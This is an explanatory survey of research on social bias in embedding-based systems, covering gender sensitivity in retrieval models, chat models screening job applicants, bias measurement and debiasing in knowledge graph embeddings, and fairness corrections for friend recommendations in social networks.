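Search engines use similar models to match queries with documents. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traced how gendered words affect scores inside five fairly small models of this kind. The study used 118 queries that do not mention gender, such as "career opportunities nurse", and three versions of each document, differing only in their use of male, female or neutral words. Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the neutral version usually scored highest, and the male version tended to score higher than the female one.

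To find the source of the differences, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on two versions of a document, copied some of its internal numbers from one run into the other, and measured how much the score changed. Copying the gendered word's vector before the first layer changed the score, which was almost inevitable because the two versions differ only in that word at that point. In most of the models, a few attention heads in the last layers carried the difference into the document's final vector. Replacing the output of these heads with its average generally reduced the differences.

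The same heads also match words in the query with words in the document. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document that contains "partner" has an advantage over one with a gendered word because it repeats a word from the query. Part of the neutral documents' lead therefore comes from ordinary word matching, not bias.

Chen and colleagues also tried to control the effect by adding a vector for the difference between male and female versions. Adding it to the attention heads shifted the models towards male or female documents as intended, but when it was added to the input vectors, the differences shrank whichever direction the vector pointed, which could simply be the effect of noise. Because the heads combine gender with word matching, changing them might also make search results less relevant, a question the researchers leave open.

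### Chat models as screeners

An employer can also ask a chat model to judge applicants directly, and many recent chat models favour women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of profiles with the same qualifications but different names, using about 6,000 real American job advertisements. For each profile, the model answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

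GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names, and men's names 1.92 points more often than women's. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Of the twelve newer models that Gao and colleagues tested on gender, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap.

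Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, had the largest gender gap. Out of 48,048 pairs, it approved only the woman in 3,926 and only the man in 1,137, a difference equal to 5.80% of all pairs. GPT-5.4-mini approved only the man in 1,738 pairs and only the woman in 1,684, so its average gap was close to zero. It still gave the two applicants different answers in 7% of pairs, which shows that a model can treat individuals arbitrarily even with no average gap.

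Gao and colleagues attribute the change since 2023 to alignment, the later training that shapes a chat model's behaviour. They did not test this explanation, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. Alignment could also explain why the chat models' results differ from Wilson and Caliskan's, since contrastive training teaches an embedding model which texts belong together, not how to treat applicants. But the difference might also come from the tasks, because the chat models judged one profile at a time while the embedding models ranked a large pool of résumés.

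Averages can also hide differences between occupations. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. A classifier identified the gender with 81% accuracy even without direct references to it. The average gender gap in screening scores was near zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), which covers the same research, adds that the biases accumulate from résumé writing to the shortlist.

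The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small chat models on 40 invented advertisements. Assertive wording, such as "competitive" and "decisive", lowered the scores the models gave women, while cooperative wording partly reversed the penalty. In the main comparison, the two kinds of advertisement also had different job titles, such as Regional Director and Patient Care Coordinator, so the wording may not be the only cause.

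Kitahara and Yamaguchi also cite an audit with more than 360,000 résumés in which leading chat models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested likewise tended to rank Black women above Black men. An audit of race alone or gender alone could miss this pattern.

### From simulations to real employers

These simulations can identify a cause. If two résumés differ only in the name, the name must cause any difference in their scores. But simulations can't show how many employers rank applicants by cosine similarity, what their applicants' résumés look like or what recruiters do with the ranked list. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, similarly distinguishes a hiring tool's behaviour from the outcomes of the hiring process around it.

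One study gives good evidence that hiring software can disadvantage a group in practice, but the algorithms it examined did not use text embeddings. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied decisions pymetrics made about applicants to several employers. The company's algorithms assess people by how they play games. They recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position. In 10.62% of positions they had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning they recommended Black applicants at a substantially lower rate. Employers were likely to reject anyone without a recommendation before a human had considered the application.

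Human reviewers may not correct a biased recommendation. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. Even when the advice was only moderately biased, participants followed it up to 90% of the time.

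## Do knowledge graph embeddings encode social bias, and can it be removed?

Knowledge graph embeddings encode social bias. Embeddings of Wikidata, the open collection of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, link men with banking and women with nursing, and researchers have found similar patterns for ethnicity, religion and nationality. Developers can remove the measured association with the same subtraction that works for word embeddings. How much this helps is less clear, because algorithms trained on the same facts rank occupations very differently, and most research has measured the vectors rather than an application's answers.

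### How a model scores a fact

TransE treats a relation as a step from the subject of a fact to its object. If (Mona Lisa, created by, Leonardo da Vinci) is true, the vector for "Mona Lisa" plus the vector for "created by" should land near the vector for "Leonardo da Vinci". For a subject h, a relation r and an object t, the score is

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

A perfect match scores zero, and the score falls as the gap widens. Some versions compare the two sides with a dot product instead of a distance:

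f(h, r, t) = (h + r) · t

ComplEx uses complex numbers, which have an ordinary part and a part that is a multiple of i, the square root of −1. Its score is

f(h, r, t) = Re(Σ hₖ rₖ t̄ₖ)

The sum runs over the entries k of the three vectors. The bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part, and Re keeps only the real part of the result. This lets a fact score differently from its reverse, which is necessary for a relation such as "is the mother of" that holds in only one direction. For vectors with a single entry, h = 1, r = i and t = i, the score is 1 · i · (−i) = 1. With subject and object swapped, it is i · i · 1 = −1. DistMult, a simpler related model, uses only real numbers and gives both directions the same score.

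Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues at Amazon published the first study of social bias in such embeddings, *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (2019). They trained the dot-product version of TransE on Wikidata, with 200 numbers per entity. For every recorded fact, they made 1,000 false ones by replacing the subject or object at random, and trained the model to pick out the true one. They also trained TransE and ComplEx on FB3M, a part of the older fact collection Freebase, because ComplEx would have taken too much computation on all of Wikidata.

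### Why the usual comparisons fail

In word embeddings, a researcher can test for bias by comparing how close "nurse" lies to "she" and to "he". Fisher and colleagues argue that the equivalent test for knowledge graph embeddings, checking whether a woman's vector lies closer to "nurse" than to "doctor", is the wrong measure because the model never uses that distance. The model first combines the person's vector with the relation's vector, then compares the result with the profession's vector.

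A knowledge graph embedding model can predict one profession for a person whose vector is closer to another. Suppose a person is at (1, 0), "nurse" at (1.5, 0.5) and "doctor" at (1, 2). The person is 0.71 away from "nurse" and 2 away from "doctor". But if the vector for "has profession" is (0, 2), then person plus relation is (1, 2), which is exactly where "doctor" is and 1.58 away from "nurse". A model that scores professions by their distance from this sum would predict "doctor".

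Comparing the scores of a man and a woman avoids this problem, but the resulting rankings can contradict the recorded gender counts and depend heavily on the pair chosen. Fisher and colleagues subtracted Michelle Obama's score for each profession from Barack Obama's. Ballet dancer ranked high on the "male" list, although Wikidata has more female ballet dancers (1,738) than male ones (1,126). The most "female" profession was lawyer, with 55,205 men and 5,691 women on record. Military commander was also among the 20 most "female" professions, with 1,077 men and no women. When the team compared Donald and Melania Trump instead, only three of the top 20 "male" professions and one of the top 20 "female" ones were the same.

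The dot-product formula explains the noise. The relation's contribution is the same for both people and cancels, which leaves

(barack + r) · p − (michelle + r) · p = (barack − michelle) · p

where p is the profession's vector. The difference between the two people's vectors reflects everything that the graph records about one of them and not the other, and gender is only a small part of that. Averaging over many men and women would reduce the noise, but it would introduce a different error. Most military commanders in Wikidata are men, so men would score higher on average simply because the model had learned their actual jobs. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know whether gender alone changes the score.

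### Making a person slightly "more male"

Their solution is to change one person's gender a little and leave everything else alone. Write e for the person's vector. The model's own opinion of how male the person is, relative to female, is

m = f(e, has gender, male) − f(e, has gender, female)

The program works out how m changes with each entry of e and takes a small step of size α in the direction that raises it most:

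new e = e + α · ∂m/∂e

It then computes how much the step changes the score of each profession:

change = f(new e, has profession, p) − f(e, has profession, p)

The bias score of a profession is the average change over everyone in the graph. A positive number means that the model scores the profession as more likely when a person's embedding is made more male. People keep their recorded jobs, so a male commander's high score for "commander" no longer counts as bias.

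For TransE with a dot product, the calculation becomes very simple. Writing g for the "has gender" vector,

m = (e + g) · male − (e + g) · female = (e + g) · (male − female)

so ∂m/∂e is just male − female. The step adds α(male − female) to the person's vector, and the profession's score changes by

change = α (male − female) · p

The person's vector has dropped out. The change is the same for Barack Obama, Michelle Obama and everyone else, so averaging over millions of people makes no difference. Take male = (1, 0), female = (0, 1), banker = (0.7, 0.2), nurse = (0.3, 0.6) and α = 0.01, the value Fisher and colleagues used. Male minus female is (1, −1), which gives

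banker: 0.01 × (0.7 − 0.2) = +0.005

nurse: 0.01 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.003

For this version of TransE, the new measure is, apart from a constant factor, the projection onto a gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for words. The step size α affects every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. Unlike word embeddings, a knowledge graph has one "male" entity and one "female" entity, linked to everybody's record, so researchers don't have to estimate the direction from word pairs.

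With other score functions, the measure captures more than a plain projection would. ComplEx's score is also linear in the person's vector, so the change in score is again the same for everyone, but it also depends on the vectors for "has gender" and "has profession", which a plain projection would ignore. With the distance version of TransE, the change depends on the person's initial vector, so averaging over people affects the result.

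### Bankers, priests and nurses

The table shows some of Fisher and colleagues' results for TransE on Wikidata. They calculated the scores once towards "male" and once towards "female", so all are positive. They kept only professions with at least 20 people.

| Profession | Leans towards | Score | Men on record | Women on record | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 | 4.0% |
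| Engineer | Male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 | 3.9% |
| Priest | Male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 | 1.2% |
| Homekeeper | Female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 | 99.7% |
| Activist | Female | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 | 61.0% |
| Nurse | Female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 | 89.9% |

The most extreme professions also included some that are gendered by definition or nearly so, such as baritone and nun. Nobody would want software to treat men and women as equally likely to be nuns. Fisher and colleagues let each user decide which professions should be neutral.

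The scores mostly follow the counts, but not completely. Priests are more often male than bankers are, yet "banker" has the higher male score. "Activist" has a slightly higher female score than "nurse", though women are a much smaller majority of activists than of nurses. The small share of women in Wikidata partly explains the score for "activist". The master's thesis *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Bourli, 2021) used a version of Wikidata in which about 16% of the people were women, so a profession that is 61% female is very unusual. But that doesn't explain why nurses score no higher, or why bankers outrank priests. A profession's vector also reflects its holders' schools, employers, countries and centuries, and Fisher and colleagues could not trace these mismatches to any one of them.

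ComplEx gave similar results on the Freebase data. Detective, trumpeter and statistician were among the most male professions, and fashion model, nurse and flight attendant among the most female. Memoirist had almost as high a female score as nurse (0.148 against 0.152), although the data had 30 female and 35 male memoirists.

### Ethnicity, religion and nationality

The same calculation can compare any two values of an attribute, as long as those values are entities in the graph. When Fisher and colleagues compared people whom Wikidata labels Jewish with people it labels African American, the professions that leaned most towards "Jewish" included economist and entrepreneur, and those that leaned towards "African American" included basketball coach, boxer and rapper. They call some of these associations potentially harmful stereotypes.

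Their measure identified "publisher" as a Jewish profession, even though the graph had 18 African American publishers and only 16 Jewish ones. They took this as evidence that the measure finds biases that counting would miss. But Wikidata had 16,280 people labelled African American and 1,588 labelled Jewish. About one in 100 of the Jewish entries was a publisher, compared with one in 900 of the African American ones, so a count adjusted for group size would have found the same association. "Academic" and "pornographic actor" are better examples of associations that counting would miss. Both leaned towards "African American", although both were slightly more common among the Jewish entries, relative to group size. But there were only six Jewish academics and nine Jewish pornographic actors, so even these results may be noise.

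For religion, Fisher and colleagues compared Catholics with Muslims. Most of the top professions were religious offices, but "editor" leaned towards Catholics, and "terrorist", which was recorded for 37 Muslims and one Catholic, was among the 20 professions that leaned most towards Muslims. For nationality, "professional wrestler" leaned towards the United States and "civil servant" towards the United Kingdom. The researchers report that the British scores followed the counts less closely. This may be due to an error in their table, which lists 260 barristers in the United States and five in the United Kingdom, possibly because the columns were swapped.

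Each of these scores is relative, like a WEAT score. "Economist" might lean towards "Jewish" in a comparison with "African American" but away from "Jewish" in a comparison with "German". Fisher and colleagues mention that one could compare one group with the average of all the others, but the result would depend heavily on which groups one included.

### Do other algorithms and countries give the same ranking?

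Das, Guda and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity matters*, tested how robust Fisher and colleagues' measure is. They extracted the facts about people from 13 parts of the world (twelve countries and the Arabian Peninsula), combined them into one graph of 22 million facts, and trained TransE and ComplEx on it. Then they used the measure to rank each country's occupations.

They compared two rankings by taking the top 20, 50 or 80 occupations from each and computing the Jaccard similarity, the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share two occupations have a similarity of 2/38, or 0.05. For the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, the top 20 from TransE and the top 20 from ComplEx had nothing in common, for male or for female occupations.

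Kenya's unusually high similarity of 0.70 between the two lists of 80 male occupations is close to what chance would produce, because the Kenyan data contain only 100 occupations. Two random lists of 80 drawn from those 100 would share about 64, a similarity of 0.67. The United States data contain 1,886 occupations, so random lists of 80 would have a similarity of about 0.02. The observed values were 0.01 for male occupations and 0.05 for female ones. If the lists draw on all the occupations in each country, TransE and ComplEx agreed about male occupations no better than chance in almost every country, and about female occupations roughly twice as well as chance in most countries.

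That is worse than the "low overlap" Das and colleagues describe. One likely reason is that they included any occupation with at least one man and one woman, whereas Fisher and colleagues required 20 people. A model learns the vector of a very rare occupation from only a few facts, so its score can be extreme by chance, which puts the occupation at the top of a ranking. The ComplEx lists included "charlatan" and "adventurer".

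Das and colleagues also compared the embedding's ranking with a ranking by counts. Their count score is the share of all men in the graph who have an occupation minus the share of all women who do. For the 20 most male or female occupations by this score, they averaged

1 / (rank by counts) − 1 / (rank in the embedding)

The average has an upper limit of 0.18, which it approaches when all 20 occupations fall far down the second list. With TransE, it reached 0.18 for male occupations in both the United States and Germany. Das and colleagues conclude that the algorithm alters the bias in the data. But part of the mismatch must come from the scores themselves, because the count score is large only for common occupations, such as politician and footballer, while Bourli found that the 2019 measure is mostly unrelated to how common an occupation is.

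The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. The American list of male occupations had an average similarity of 0.32 with the other twelve lists under TransE and 0.15 under ComplEx. The paper's abstract calls ComplEx more robust to the choice of country, but these figures suggest the opposite. A ComplEx score changes by the same amount for every person, and all the countries share one embedding, so an occupation should have the same ComplEx score in Kenya as in France. If Das and colleagues applied the formula as written, their ComplEx lists differ only because different occupations occur in each country's data, which reflects Wikidata's coverage rather than local stereotypes.

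Bourli's results confirm that the algorithm matters. The thesis compares TransE with TransH, which better handles relations with several answers. For example, Leonardo da Vinci was both a painter and an engineer, so TransE has to place "painter" and "engineer" close together. TransH avoids this by first projecting each entity onto a plane specific to the relation. Both algorithms were applied to the same Wikidata facts. With TransH, the correlation between an occupation's count-based bias and its projection on the gender direction was 0.86 for male occupations and 0.87 for female ones. With TransE, it was −0.14 and −0.07.

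A score for a single occupation in a single embedding is therefore weak evidence. Every team found that knowledge graph embeddings carry gender information about occupations in general, so that conclusion is much safer than the claim that "banker" is more biased than "priest".

### Does the bias lead to wrong answers?

Fisher and colleagues describe two ways the bias could do harm. A program that checks new facts before adding them to a knowledge graph might be less likely to accept that a woman is a politician. Developers had also begun to feed knowledge graph embeddings into language models, which could spread the bias to every task those models perform. The study measured only the vectors and did not test a fact checker or a language model.

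Das and Soni (2025) come close to testing the fact checker in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*. For people from 21 parts of the world, they deleted each occupation from the records of half the people who held it, then trained the embedding. They then trained a classifier to decide whether a person has a given occupation, using the vectors for the person, the relation and the occupation. The test contained the deleted facts, which are true, and an equal number of false ones. The table gives averages over all occupations and places. CompGCN is a neural network that works on the graph itself, and GeKC is a newer method that models the probability of whole facts.

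| Embedding | True facts accepted, men | True facts accepted, women | False facts accepted, men | False facts accepted, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 90% | 86% | 15% | 16% |
| DistMult | 84% | 83% | 17% | 20% |
| CompGCN | 85% | 85% | 13% | 13% |
| GeKC | 90% | 81% | 7% | 7% |

With GeKC, the classifier rejected 19% of the true facts about women and 10% of those about men. This violates equal opportunity and is the kind of error that Fisher and colleagues predicted. With CompGCN, there was no average difference. GeKC also had the largest gap between age groups on true facts, accepting 92% of those about people aged 19 to 45 and 88% of those about people aged 60 to 90. Nobody used these classifiers to edit a real knowledge graph, so the experiment shows only that the harm is possible and that the choice of algorithm affects it.

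Das and Soni's main claim is that the biases divide the world into a Global North and a Global South. They labelled each occupation in each place as leaning male, leaning female or neutral, added up the labels to get a profile of five numbers, and grouped places with similar profiles. The groups differed in average income and in measures of gender equality. But because the profile is a sum, places with more occupations on record get larger numbers, and Wikidata covers rich countries much more fully. The division may therefore partly reflect how many people from each place have an entry. GeKC also grouped Spain, New Zealand and South Korea with India and Nigeria.

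Predicting a person's occupation is a harder test for a model than accepting or rejecting a proposed one. In *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023) tested occupation prediction in three models that learn only from the graph (TransE, DistMult and RotatE) and two versions of SimKGC, which also uses the language model BERT to process a short description of each entity. They treated each model's first choice as its answer and compared hit rates for men and women, averaged over eight common occupations and a category for all others.

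The graph-only models had small gaps between men and women, of 0.1 to 4 percentage points, but they were almost always wrong, which left little room for a larger gap. TransE, for example, found 9% of the men's occupations and 5% of the women's. The two versions of SimKGC were far more accurate and had larger gaps, of 8 and 12 points, both in favour of women. The version that did better for women found 43% of women's occupations and 31% of men's.

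So a small gap can indicate a bad model, and more facts about men in the data do not necessarily lead to better predictions for them. The exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable, though, because the test included only 149 facts about women, with one about a footballer and none about a screenwriter.

Bourli asked whether predictions exaggerate the imbalance in the data. For each of the five most female occupations in Wikidata, the thesis took the ten people TransE scored highest and compared the number of women with the number expected from the occupation's actual share. Women were over-represented by 16 percentage points, or about eight people out of 50. Among the top 100 for each occupation, the excess was 0.4 points. For the five most male occupations, men were over-represented by two to four points with TransE, but under-represented by six points in the top ten with TransH. The embeddings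 can therefore amplify an imbalance, but not reliably.

### Subtracting the gender direction

Bourli and Pitoura (2020) adapted hard debiasing to knowledge graphs, and Bourli's thesis, which Pitoura supervised, develops the method further. It takes the difference between the "female" and "male" vectors, scales it to length one to get a direction d, and changes each occupation's vector p to

new p = p − λ (p · d) d

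The subtraction removes the whole gender component when λ = 1 and leaves some of it when λ is smaller. In the earlier example, λ = 0.5 changes banker from (0.7, 0.2) to (0.575, 0.325) and nurse from (0.3, 0.6) to (0.375, 0.525), which halves both bias scores. Setting λ = 1 reduces both scores to zero, but with only two entries per vector, it also makes the two occupations identical, at (0.45, 0.45). As with words, the subtraction can remove useful differences along with the bias.

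Bourli reports that the average projection of female occupations in TransE fell from 0.14 to 0.07 with λ = 0.5 and to zero with λ = 1. The formula guarantees these reductions, so they don't show whether predictions changed. A better test is whether the highest-scoring people for an occupation change. The number of occupations in which the favoured group made up at least its expected share of the top ten fell with λ = 0.5 and fell further with λ = 0.8.

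Bourli checked accuracy on the 40 occupations with the most gender bias, where the subtraction removes the most, and described the loss as small. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of bias in knowledge graphs, gives a less favourable account of the 2020 paper, reporting that the more bias the method removed, the less accurate the model became.

They also repeat Gonen and Goldberg's objection about word embeddings, that subtracting one direction may hide a bias from the score without removing it. The objection is at least as strong for knowledge graphs. A graph may record that somebody played for a women's football team or attended a women's college. These facts also shape the person's vector, and their effect may not lie along the line from "male" to "female". A model could therefore still match such people with stereotypically female occupations after the subtraction.

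### Taking gender out of people's vectors

The other approach is to change the vectors of people and leave those of occupations alone. For TransE with a dot product, the part of a score that depends on the gender direction is

(e · d)(p · d)

where e is the person's vector. This product is zero if either factor is zero, so for predicting occupations it doesn't matter whether a developer removes the component from people or from professions. For everything else it does. A person's vector also serves to predict birthplaces, spouses, awards and gender itself, and Bourli objects that removing gender from it does damage wherever an application legitimately needs to know it.

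Fisher and colleagues addressed this problem in a second paper in 2020. According to Das and colleagues, the method uses an adversarial loss to train the whole embedding to be neutral with respect to gender and other sensitive attributes. Users can then add the sensitive information back where they want it. For example, a genealogy service could use gender to predict who is whose mother, but not who is an engineer. Das and colleagues report that the method was significantly faster and more accurate than an earlier adversarial approach from 2019. However, it requires training the embedding from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. Kraft and Usbeck point out that in practice developers usually train an embedding once and reuse it in many systems.

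In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) found that a person's gender can be predicted from popular kinds of knowledge graph embedding, and trained a network to filter gender out of existing embeddings while keeping the other information. The method works like gradient reversal, but it uses a penalty for changing the vector in place of a main task, so the filtered vectors can still serve many purposes. Because the filter isn't limited to one direction, it handles the problem of the women's football team better than subtraction does. Like other adversarial methods, though, it can't guarantee that the attribute is gone.

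All these methods require someone to decide what to protect. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (2021) criticises earlier work for leaving that choice to the developer's preconceptions, so that some biases go unnoticed while others get too much attention. It proposes a framework that computes which relations are biased before debiasing. Das and colleagues doubt one of the framework's measures, a version of demographic parity, because the result depends heavily on the classifier and on the number of occupations.

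Removing gender will usually reduce accuracy somewhat when the recorded facts are unequal. Fisher and colleagues point out that one can't balance a knowledge graph by inventing female presidents of the United States. A model that ignores gender will therefore reproduce the historical record less accurately, even if it works perfectly. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) found the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness with a different kind of model, and reports that it is clearer in knowledge graphs than in the datasets researchers had used before. The loss of accuracy may not be worth it for an encyclopedia editor filling in the professions of dead politicians, but a recruiter who uses the same embedding to guess a living woman's job has much better reason to accept it.

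## Do embeddings of social networks disadvantage some groups, and what corrects it?

Embeddings of social networks can disadvantage some groups, mainly by carrying existing separation between groups over into friend recommendations. This can happen even when the software has no data on anyone's gender, race or politics. Several corrections reduce the separation on the measure they target, usually with some loss of accuracy. But the measures conflict with one another, and the experiments below all ran on stored data, so none tested a recommender in use.

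### How friendships become recommendations

DeepWalk, described earlier, learns members' vectors from random walks between friends, and homophily (people's tendency to link to others like themselves) keeps those walks largely inside groups. Suppose that 80% of everyone's friends are of their own gender. If a walk starts at a woman, the probability that the person n steps later is also a woman is

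(1 + 0.6ⁿ) / 2

which is 80% after one step, 68% after two and 61% after three. Training therefore pushes women's and men's vectors apart. Deleting gender from everyone's profile would change nothing, because the walk uses only the links.

Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, show the effect in a network of American political blogs connected by hyperlinks. They gave each blog a vector of two numbers so they could plot it. The algorithm accounted for how many links each blog had but received no information about its politics. The liberal and conservative blogs still ended up in separate parts of the plot.

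*Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) tested friend recommendations based on node2vec, a successor of DeepWalk. The 2016 data covered about 82,600 Instagram users in Los Angeles and 53,900 in London, and two users counted as friends if they followed each other. Face++ software estimated users' gender and race from their profile pictures. A classifier learned from the vectors which pairs of users were friends, then scored pairs who weren't.

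Homophily is clear in these data. In Los Angeles, 5.9% of users were Asian, and friendships between two Asian users made up 0.96% of all friendships. That share would have been about 0.35% if users had linked without regard to race and all had the same number of friends.

The table shows each group's share of the average user's friends and recommendations in Los Angeles. The paper gives each group's distance from an equal share, converted here to percentages. The last column is for Fairwalk, the correction discussed below.

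| Group | Share of users | Share of friends | Recommendations, node2vec | Recommendations, Fairwalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.6% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| African | 21.9% | 21.6% | 21.8% | 27.9% |
| Caucasian | 72.2% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Asian | 5.9% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 9.9% |

The node2vec recommendations reproduced the existing pattern of friendships almost exactly. Rahman and colleagues call this a bias because the groups received unequal shares of the recommendations. But each group's share was close to its share of the users, so no group was underrepresented overall.

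Detecting separation, however, requires looking at pairs of people, not just these averages. If Asian users saw only Asian users and nobody else saw any, the average share of Asian users would still be 5.9%.

It is less certain that recommendations make the separation worse. In *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected the profiles of more than 30,000 developers on the software platform GitHub, along with 270,000 links showing who follows whom. They divided the network into communities with an algorithm and compared how developers from developed and developing countries were spread across them. About 42% of one group would have had to change community for the two groups to have the same distribution. The team then used a link predictor to add 4% more links, as if users had accepted its suggestions. The figure fell to 38%, compared with 36% when they added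 random links instead.

In both studies, predicted links mostly preserved the existing separation. This could still matter, because a recommender that keeps suggesting the same kind of person gives the groups little chance to mix. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) gives professional networks as an example of what is at stake, citing models in which white women receive 33% fewer job leads on average, because closed circles of men pass on more leads. That research is about people's own networks and doesn't measure what a recommender adds.

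### Equal rates within and between groups

The usual way to measure fairness for links is to compare pairs of people from the same group with pairs from different groups. Write Ŷ for the predicted score of a pair, Y = 1 if the two are in fact linked, and S and S′ for their groups. The link version of demographic parity requires equal average scores, and the gap is

ΔDP = |E(Ŷ | S = S′) − E(Ŷ | S ≠ S′)|

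where E is the average. The version of equal opportunity counts only pairs who really are linked:

ΔEO = |E(Ŷ | S = S′, Y = 1) − E(Ŷ | S ≠ S′, Y = 1)|

In a network with strong homophily, an accurate predictor will have a large ΔDP because most real links are within groups. ΔEO avoids this problem, but it treats existing friendships as the correct answer.

Mattos and colleagues object that both formulas merge pairs that should stay separate. In this invented example, a system chooses which of 400 pairs to recommend to each other:

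| Pair | Possible pairs | Recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Two men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| A woman and a man | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The system recommends 60 of the 200 same-gender pairs, or 30%, the same rate as for mixed pairs, so ΔDP is zero. Yet men appear in the recommendations 160 times and women only 80 times.

This objection doesn't apply to every earlier study. Buyl and De Bie compute a separate rate for each combination of groups and report the largest difference, which would be 40 points here. Rahman and colleagues use the variance of the separate rates.

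### Who comes first in the list

A second objection applies to all of these measures. They ignore the order of the recommendations, although people mostly look at the first few. Mattos and colleagues therefore use a measure from research on search engines, called NDKL (normalised discounted KL divergence). It compares the mix of pairs in the first k places with a target mix π, for every k:

NDKL = (1/Z) Σ D(π̂ₖ ‖ π) / log₂(k + 1)

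Here π̂ₖ is the mix in the first k places, and Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(k + 1), which are largest at the top of the list. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions p is from another set q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the target is 50% pairs of men, 20% mixed pairs and 30% pairs of women. If the first five recommendations are all pairs of men, D is log(1/0.5), or 0.69. If they include two pairs of men, one mixed pair and two pairs of women, D is 0.03. Both lists could match the target exactly over the first ten places, and a measure based only on those ten as a whole would then give them the same score.

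The choice of target matters more than the formula. Mattos and colleagues take their target, π, from the existing network. If 90% of present links join people of the same gender, a list with 90% same-gender pairs, evenly spread, counts as fair. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, point out that this target stops a recommender from amplifying an imbalance but doesn't correct it. Lowering ΔDP works against the imbalance, since in a segregated network ΔDP falls only when mixed pairs get higher scores than the existing links would suggest. A recommender usually can't satisfy both criteria.

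### Distance in the network

*k-hop Fairness* (Marey, Viard and Laclau, 2026) raises a different problem. Suppose a network has one cluster where blue and red members already mix and another that is entirely blue. The easiest way to predict more blue–red links without losing much accuracy is to add them in the mixed cluster, where such links are already common. This improves ΔDP but leaves the members of the all-blue cluster as cut off as before.

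Their solution is to measure fairness separately for people at each distance. Two people are k hops apart if the shortest path between them has k links, so friends are one hop apart and friends of friends are two. For a person v, the exposure to group s is the average, over everyone exactly k hops away, of the predicted score if that person belongs to s and zero otherwise:

fₛ(v) = mean over w at distance k of h(v, w) · [w belongs to s]

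If a woman has ten people two hops away, and the two men among them each have a score of 0.5, her exposure to men is (0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.1. Averaging over all women gives women's exposure to men at that distance, and the same calculation gives men's exposure to men. The k-hop gap is the largest difference between any two groups' exposure to the same group. If men's exposure to men were 0.25 and women's were 0.1, the gap would be at least 0.15. Every person counts equally in these averages, whereas a few well-connected members can dominate ΔDP.

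In tests on five networks, ordinary link predictors tended to have their largest gaps at the distances where the network was most divided. That was usually one hop, but the political blog network was also markedly divided at four hops. The existing fairness methods that Marey and colleagues tried did not target the gap at any distance.

Their correction adjusts the predicted scores of pairs exactly k hops apart until the gap shrinks. At one hop, it did not reduce accuracy, but people one hop apart are already friends, so changing their scores doesn't change what anybody sees. At two hops, where most useful recommendations are, the correction could reduce accuracy substantially, because it changes the scores of friends of friends, who often become friends. At longer distances, the loss was small. Changing the network instead of the scores can affect several distances at once. Adding links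 to the political blogs network to reduce the division at two hops also reduced it at one hop, but increased it at three.

### Changing the walk

Fairwalk corrects the problem at its source, the random walk. An ordinary walk chooses the next person at random from all of someone's friends. Fairwalk first chooses a group at random from those represented among the friends, and then a friend from that group. The probability of stepping from u to a friend v is

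P(u → v) = 1 / (number of groups among u's friends × number of u's friends in v's group)

For a person with nine male friends and one female friend, the chance that the walk steps to the woman rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chance for each man falls from 0.1 to 0.056. The walks then pass through minority members more often, which gives the algorithm more data for their vectors.

Rahman and colleagues found that Fairwalk made same-gender and same-race recommendations less common and mixed ones more common. The variance in recommendation rates across types of pairs fell by 61% for gender and 68% for race in Los Angeles, and by 91% and 61% in London. Precision and recall on friendships held back from training were always lower than with node2vec, and the drop was larger for race than for gender.

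One goal of Rahman and colleagues was to give every group an equal share of recommendations, regardless of its size. In Los Angeles, that would mean recommending each Asian user about twelve times as often as each Caucasian user. Fairwalk got only partway there, and they mention that developers could tune it to other goals, such as recommending each group in proportion to its real-world share.

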